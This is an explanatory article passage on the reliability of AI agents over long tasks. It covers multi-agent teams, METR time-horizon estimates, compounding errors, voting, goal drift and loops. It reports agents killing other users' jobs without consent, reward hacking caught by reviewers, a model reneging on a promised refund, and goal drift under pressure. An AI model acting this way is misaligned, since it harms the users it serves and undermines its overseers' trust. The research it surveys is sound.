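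Another model was used to label the transcripts and help explain the gap. In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents, noticed the missed patients less often, and were less likely to attempt a repair when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams, but the difference was 4 points among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and repairing. This supports the explanation that these behaviours account for much of the gap. However, the labelling model had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence for each one. In the news task, the same behaviours clearly explained part of the gap for only one model.

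Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models a little. In the sepsis task, telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety wasn't enough. Making one of them the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, though results varied across models. The most reliable remedy was to appoint a safety lead and also have the manager write down what the whole system had to achieve before dividing the work. It brought teams back to the level of single agents in the sepsis task and close to it in the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

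The document seems to work differently from the lead. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each programmer's own decisions more cautious, because it didn't make agents test more or notice more harm. They used only Claude models and chose tasks where earlier research had found a gap, so the results don't show how common such gaps are.

### Agents that work for different people

Agents that share a cluster may have different goals. Paliskara and colleagues gave each user a separate agent and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs than their shared token budget could cover. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinators achieved 64%. With Sonnet 5, the teams achieved 12% and the coordinators 32%.

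As Sonnet 5 teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models instead killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so agents can score well on total value through behaviour that the affected users would object to. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the Claude teams at every size.

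Sharing information wasn't always enough. In a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. Some patients' details were spread over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed such a patient, one of the agents had all the relevant facts. Instructions to book a same-day visit and to act on what other callers reported raised the teams' success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator received no such instructions, so this doesn't show that teams are better than a coordinator.

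In another setting, personal assistants filled a shared food order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs it was still unread when the agent checked out. Letting only a lead agent check out made no difference. When Paliskara and colleagues had the software block checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the block. The agent on the cluster could have the same safeguard if the harness blocked any restart of the month-long run while a worker's report was unread.

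## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

A score of 70% on a set of puzzle games doesn't show whether an agent can handle a day of debugging. The time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the time a skilled person would need for the same task, which is easier to picture. The New York Times has compared a chart of time horizons to Moore's law, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that a horizon is a statistical estimate and not a direct measurement of anything physical. How far it can be relied on depends on how METR estimates it.

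### From timed experts to a curve

The test set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. A typical task is to implement a function or train a classifier, and a program decides whether the result passes. The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours.
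2. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, within limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for reward hacking and correct the scores where they find it.
3. A program fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. METR reads off the lengths at which this curve crosses 50% and 80%.

About four people attempt a typical task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. For 29% of the tasks, there are no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so an expert supplies a figure instead.

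METR set out the formula for the curve in a research note of March 2026. If t is the length of a task in human time, it amounts to

P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + (t / h)^β )

The fit chooses h and β separately for each model, so as to make the observed results as probable as possible. When t equals h, the chance of success is ½, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

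80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on half-hour tasks and 20% of its runs on eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of 16 as the length grows by the same factor, so β is 1. The odds are even at two hours, which is the agent's 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is half an hour. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a β of 0.5 would succeed in 33% of its runs on eight-hour tasks, more than the first agent, but its 80% horizon would be only seven and a half minutes.

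Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families and gives each task in a large family less weight. To get a 95% interval for the horizon, it repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and runs at random, refits the curve each time, and measures how much the horizon varies.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance varies widely from task to task. When GPT-5's horizon stood at 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of them on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. All of an agent's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if METR's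 fitted curves were right and runs were independent.

How much it helps to rerun an agent after it fails depends on how its successes are spread across tasks, and real agents fall between two extremes. If an agent has an independent 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt, five attempts would solve a task 67% of the time. If it always solves one task in five and never solves the others, five attempts are no better than one.

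The contractors METR uses for comparison have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without the context an experienced team member would have, like a new hire or a freelancer. The Hugging Face engineers who found the repeated random seed had built the training run and already tested most of its changes. A contractor would have needed longer to make the same diagnosis, so it would count as a longer task on METR's scale than it was for the engineers.

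A 50% success rate is also far below what most work requires. By the formula, the first agent in the example would have a 99% horizon of 73 seconds, compared with a 50% horizon of two hours. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could determine the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are very similar.

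### Results from 2019 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, which multiplies it by about 3.3 each year. An exponential curve fitted these results much better than a straight line.

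METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so the upper end of the scale is based mostly on estimates. The table gives some of the new horizons and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra reported in March.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
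|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR also corrected an error in its fitting method that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are a little high.

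The new tasks made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For those released since 2024, it was 89 days. Part of the change came from the revised test. GPT-4's estimate fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. Over the 32 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the old estimates show 5.7 doublings and the new ones 6.5. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The two versions of the test also share 155 tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes, so their agreement on the general trend is not independent confirmation.

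By February 2026 the test was running out of hard tasks. It had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. The upper end of the interval for its time horizon, 66 hours, is more than twice as long as the longest task in the set. That limit comes from the shape of the fitted curve, since no agent had attempted a task that long. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

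On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with a new set of tasks. It added tasks far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended ones that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

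At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, which is three times the annual growth that Kwa and colleagues measured. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within the interval that METR had already given for models since 2023, so it isn't a sign of further acceleration in 2026.

Forecasters have struggled to keep up with this pace. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. After Opus 4.6's result, she raised her guess to over 100 hours on tasks like those in the older set. A working week is close to the top of her first range and well below her second guess, but the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

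### How the choice of curve and tasks affects the estimate

METR found that its method can give a model a shorter 50% horizon when the model does better on short tasks. Opus 4.6, like other models, occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

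A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and fit the longer tasks more closely.

Failures on longer tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The fitted curve also reflected its results on tasks of two to four hours, none of which it solved. The essay objects to drawing conclusions about the pace of AI, or about the race between the United States and China, from what it counts as just 14 samples.

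METR tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that assume no particular shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the others. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise.

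The choice of tasks affects the estimate more than the choice of curve does. METR considers task choice the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from a handful of machine learning problems that Opus 4.6 solved in nearly all its runs and Opus 4.5 in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimisation problem. METR therefore suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can change an estimate. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon of most other models by no more than 5 to 10%.

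### Errors in the human times

People differ widely in how long they take to finish the same task. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times will be there partly because someone was unusually slow or an expert guessed too high, so an agent that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it has done.

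METR used two methods to estimate how errors in its task lengths affect the measured horizons. It first capped every task at eight hours, on the assumption that some of the longest lengths were overestimates, and this lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. It also added increasing amounts of random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested a reduction of about 30% for the leading models, but METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

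Counting people's failed attempts changes the estimate in the other direction. If one person finishes a task in three hours and three others give up, METR's average includes only the three hours, which is a poor estimate of how long the task takes an expert. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

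ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The intervals around the horizons widened by only 14%, because random errors in many tasks partly cancel. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the errors would not cancel, and every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon would then be about 5 hours or about 28 hours instead of 12.

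The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every variation. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, so the doubling time stays the same.

An error in the task times changes the trend only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour but its sixteen-hour tasks take eight. An apparent rise from one hour to sixteen is four doublings, but the true rise is three, so the true doubling time is a third longer. ErnestScribbler points out one possible error of this kind: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. The times for the longest tasks are also the hardest to check, because people completed so few of those tasks under timed conditions.

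### Whether human time measures difficulty for an agent

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, which estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. They used METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI models, and replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve f:

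log-odds of success = α − β f(log t)

Here α is the model's ability, β is the same for every model, and f converts human time into difficulty. The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person 25 minutes are only slightly harder for an AI than tasks that take 3 minutes. A model therefore needs only a little more ability to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but much more to move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten and look the same on METR's chart.

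Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on families of tasks left out of the fit. It predicted success better than the straight line on all twelve of their measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new horizon estimates for some of those models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. This probably helps explain why GPT-4's horizon moved so much when METR changed its tasks. Where difficulty barely depends on length, a small change in the success rate shifts the 50% point a long way.

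They don't dispute the exponential growth. The method doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the steady rise over time isn't built into the formula. When they plotted the abilities α, rescaled to fit the same axes, the chart was almost identical to METR's, and closer to it than their own corrected horizons were. METR's straight-line method may therefore measure general ability on these tasks well, but time less well.

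Forecasts depend most on the shape of f beyond 30 hours, which nobody knows. If f has another flat stretch between one week and ten weeks, a modest improvement could take a model from finishing one-week tasks to finishing ten-week tasks, and the improvement would look much larger than it was. Where f is steep, a model could improve steadily and still appear to have stalled.

The curve also doesn't show when an agent goes wrong during a long task, because it compares the final results of different tasks. Reading it as a rate of failure within a single task assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is like a whole one-hour task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* tested this kind of assumption on a controlled task and found that it did not hold.

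### Whether the tasks are too tidy

A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike most work. Each has complete instructions, needs no knowledge of earlier conversations and ends in a result that a program can score. The agents' training favours such tasks, so the horizon measured on them is probably longer than the horizon for a job with vague aims and several people to satisfy.

METR agrees with much of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its set. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do all jobs, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It included open-ended tasks in the November update partly to measure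 what the older set missed.

METR argues that the growth trend generalizes better than the horizon lengths themselves, because it found similar exponential growth in other domains, though from different starting points. But the method relies on human time to predict how hard a task is for an agent. In some domains it predicts this poorly, and there a horizon provides little information even if the curve is fitted carefully. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the correlation was low for questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

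*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are many times longer than the ones OpenAI and Google report from their own work. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a particular job therefore needs a test that resembles that job. The METR figure is more useful for comparing one year's models with the next year's.

### Tests built in other ways

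The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Its score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

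These scores can be roughly compared with METR's by converting them to odds of success, which rose 27-fold in a year, from 1/39 to about 0.7. On METR's curve with β = 1, the odds on a given task are proportional to the horizon, so the same gain would require a horizon 27 times as long. A doubling every 3.6 months would give only tenfold growth in a year. The conversion is rough because freelance projects vary too much to follow a single curve. Still, the rise suggests that agents are improving on more than tidy, automatically scored tasks. At 41.3%, the best agent still falls short of the professional on most projects.

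*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept the agent's changes. This is a higher standard than passing tests, because maintainers also reject working code that is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, a combination of many benchmarks. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result is consistent with the gap METR found between automatic scores and a judgement of the whole result.

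Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep doing simple things sensibly for a very long time, which none of these measures isolates. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, has models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets prices, and a simulation decides what customers buy. Each step is easy, but the number of steps makes the task hard. A full run can use more than 20 million tokens, and a forgotten delivery or an unpaid fee has consequences weeks later.

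*Vending-Bench* scores an agent by its net worth at the end of the run, so it doesn't need a pass mark or timings of human experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907, while a single human player finished with $844. A second version, *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and scores the final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about $5,000 in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026.

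A score in dollars is hard to convert into a task length, and a better pricing strategy can raise it as much as better endurance can. Variation between runs is more informative about endurance. In the original test, even models that made a good profit on average had runs in which they misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and the business never recovered.

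## How long runs go wrong

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from an error, has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). Over the 300 turns of the diagnosis on the cluster, its chance falls to 5%. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten as soon as it makes them, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. Its success rate then rises to 90% over 100 steps and 74% over 300.

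### Whether errors in generated text must accumulate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that this arithmetic always applies to language models because they write one token at a time. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides give the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. LeCun states on the slide that this assumes independent errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, adds that it assumes the model can't recover from errors. Miranda accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes the systems people run, especially those in which a program checks the output.

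The assumption that a model can't recover from mistakes is the one that fails most clearly. A model can't delete a token, but it can write that the last line was wrong and continue from a corrected one. If 1% of tokens were fatal, one of QwQ-32B's 15,000-token solutions to a block puzzle would be correct about once in 10⁶⁵ attempts. A tiny e could make the formula fit, but e would then count only the mistakes that the model never corrects, rather than ordinary mistakes.

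An agent's ability to repair earlier errors also changes how its success rate varies with the length of a run. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of breaking a sound run and a 10% chance of repairing a broken one. The share of sound runs then settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%, where breakages and repairs balance, and is the same after 100 steps as after 10,000. If some errors are permanent, the share again decays exponentially. For example, if each step also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of overwriting a file that has no copy, only about a third of runs are still sound after 10,000 steps.

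The assumption that errors are independent also fails, though the consequences are less clear. When errors cluster, more runs are free of them than if the same number were scattered. But if one error makes the next more likely, the average error rate also rises.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar arithmetic to METR's results. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance on a task of length t is

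P(success) = (1/2)^(t / h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Ord found that this fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

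Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons are 59 and 15 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, not far from the 0.32 expected with a constant failure rate. For GPT-5, *tdko's shortform* gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. With a constant rate, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. That is still inside METR's 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes, so GPT-5's result alone doesn't refute the constant-rate model.

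The gap between the task length a model can complete 50% of the time and the length it can complete 80% of the time is wider for newer models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Cotra gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* put the 80% horizon of the best public models at a bit over an hour.

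| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | a bit over 1 hour | about 0.1 |

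(The first three rows use METR's original tasks, so they differ from the horizons on its later set.)

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted the Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter k:

P(success) = exp( −(t / s)^k )

Here s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. In the analysis, k was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, which implies that the 80% horizon is 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person would succeed more often on very long tasks than an agent with the same 50% horizon. Ord also warned that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, even though the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

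*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that METR's curve can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on, because the curve compares different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of thirty minutes. Across all of them, the agent fails 41% of the time in the first hour. Of the runs that survive, 21% fail in the second hour and 11% in the third. The overall failure rate falls because most runs on hard tasks fail early, even though the rate for each task is constant. The same curve is also compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task. Ord himself had raised the problem of mixed tasks in a footnote in 2025.

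Tasks of similar length differ a great deal in difficulty. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, Opus 4.5 succeeded on a quarter of tasks that take a person two to four hours and on about half of those that take four to sixteen. A failure rate per minute can't explain this result, whether the rate rises or falls during a task, because it can't make longer tasks easier.

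The 80% horizons are also sensitive to small changes in the results. When METR reanalysed Opus 4.6 without its failures on very short tasks, the ratio rose above 0.2. The measured 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely depends on length, so a slightly different success rate would change them a lot. Ord's 0.32 was a fair rule of thumb for the models of early 2025 but is too optimistic for later ones. An engineer can't use either of his versions to work out whether an agent is more likely to make a mistake at turn 300 than at turn 3.

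### Failure rates within a single run

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* scored each step of a run separately, using chains of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplied its current number by the next entry in one list and added the next entry in the other. Each 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain.

Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the loss in Qwen and about half of it in gpt-oss. The first hour of a two-hour task may therefore be harder than a one-hour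 task.

Errors also became more frequent within these runs, and the second 24 steps went much worse than the first. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise reports that the failure rate accelerates, with success collapsing in as few as 16 steps when agents chose their own steps. It gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100, but a single agent with that reliability would complete 8 steps only 2% of the time. A mixture of very reliable and very unreliable cases could produce such numbers, because the reliable ones supply nearly all the successes in longer runs. Average reliability per step is therefore a poor predictor of how any particular agent will do.

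### How one mistake leads to others

Research on imitation learning offers one explanation of why runs deteriorate. A model that imitates experts learns what they do in the situations they encounter. A mistake may put the model in a situation that no expert would have reached, where its training helps little, so it makes more mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Suppose a learner departs from the expert with probability ε per step, measured in situations the expert would reach, and each bad step costs at most 1. In the worst case it never recovers, so an error at the first step of T spoils all T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives a cost that grows with the square of the length, and their bound is

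learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + εT²

With ε = 0.001, a run of 30 steps has at most 0.9 extra bad steps and a run of 300 has at most 90, so the bound grows a hundredfold when the run is ten times as long.

With Geoffrey Gordon, they analysed a remedy the following year, in which the trainer retrains the learner on an expert's corrections of its own runs. Now ε measures errors in the learner's own situations, including those that follow a mistake. Leaving out a small term that shrinks with more training, the bound becomes

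learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uεT

where u is the most that one wrong step can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert could always put things right at a cost of 3, a run of 300 steps at ε = 0.001 would lose at most 0.9. But if a single wrong step can ruin the rest of the run even for an expert, u is as large as T and the square comes back. Training on one's own mistakes helps only where recovery is possible. Reinforcement learning shares part of this advantage, though the model gets a score and not an expert's correction.

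Language models have a further problem because each mistake remains in the context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated its effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn, the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on.

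To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length, researchers inserted varying numbers of false answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model erred in a later turn. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. In a separate test, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

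The models without reasoning behaved like predictors continuing a document, as with the log full of mistyped commands, while the reasoning models behaved more like agents trying to get the sum right. This suggests letting a model reason before each action, and restarting it from a checked record when failed attempts have filled its context.

When a model can't recover from errors, raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% extends the run it completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. On a test of single steps, the same gain looks negligible.

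### Voting on very small steps

Another way to stop errors from accumulating is to have a model answer each step several times. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of the model that saw only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, so no earlier error could mislead it. The program kept sampling answers until one led all others by a fixed number of votes. It also discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these signs tend to accompany errors.

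If each sample is right with probability p, and all wrong samples agree with one another, the winner is right with probability

p^k / ( p^k + (1 − p)^k )

If each sampled answer is right 99% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps, so the whole puzzle comes out right 34% of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises this to 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which makes very long runs practical. Using a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and a lead of three, the system made every move correctly.

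The result shows that a system built from language models can complete a million steps without failing. But the researchers supplied the strategy, and an ordinary program could print the moves almost at once. The method needs steps small enough that their answers can be compared exactly, and a complete description of the position that fits in a short prompt. Voting also corrects only errors that vary between samples. If the model's most frequent answer is wrong at one step in 100,000, a million steps include ten such steps, and adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win at each of them. On the cluster, for example, every copy of the model might rate the split across two chips as too unlikely a cause to test.

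### Goal drift

The remaining failures concern an agent's goal or its beliefs about its progress. An agent can carry out every step competently while drifting from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave agents an explicit goal for managing a simulated stock portfolio, then exposed them to pressure to pursue a competing goal. For example, an agent might have to limit the emissions of the companies it invests in while receiving messages that urge it to make more profit.

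All the models drifted from their goals to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with the models' growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context as the context got longer. An agent that has spent 50 turns buying one kind of share has a context full of such purchases, and it may keep making them despite an instruction at the top to do otherwise.

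*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which mostly kept to their goals, even under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Models can therefore still drift when they take over another model's work. Repeating the original goal whenever the harness compacts the context should help, as should handing over files and results rather than the whole transcript. In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues still list quiet drift among the typical failures of long runs.

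### Loops and breakdowns

Every model that Backlund and Petersson tested on *Vending-Bench* in early 2025 had some runs that failed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. When it couldn't restock the machine, it tried to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow. The simulation kept charging the daily $2 fee, which the model tried to report to the FBI as a financial crime. Other runs got stuck in repeated complaints or expressions of despair, and few recovered.

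Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when a model's context window filled up and when the run broke down. The breakdowns resemble a pattern that Sinha and colleagues produced deliberately. A false belief enters the record, the model writes several turns that take it for granted, and those turns make another like them more likely.

Recent models have larger balances, which suggests that such breakdowns have become rarer, though a few bad runs may not show in an average. In the second version of the test, Andon Labs found a different fault in Opus 4.6. The model pursued profit so single-mindedly that it promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay it.

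A harness can catch the simplest loops by counting identical calls that return identical results. Loops in which the wording changes every time are harder to detect. A limit on turns without measurable progress, such as a sale or a newly passed test, would catch more of these, but it would also interrupt an agent that needs many turns to read code. Once the harness has found a loop, it can start a new session from the files instead of the transcript, which removes the text that kept the loop going.

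### False reports of completion

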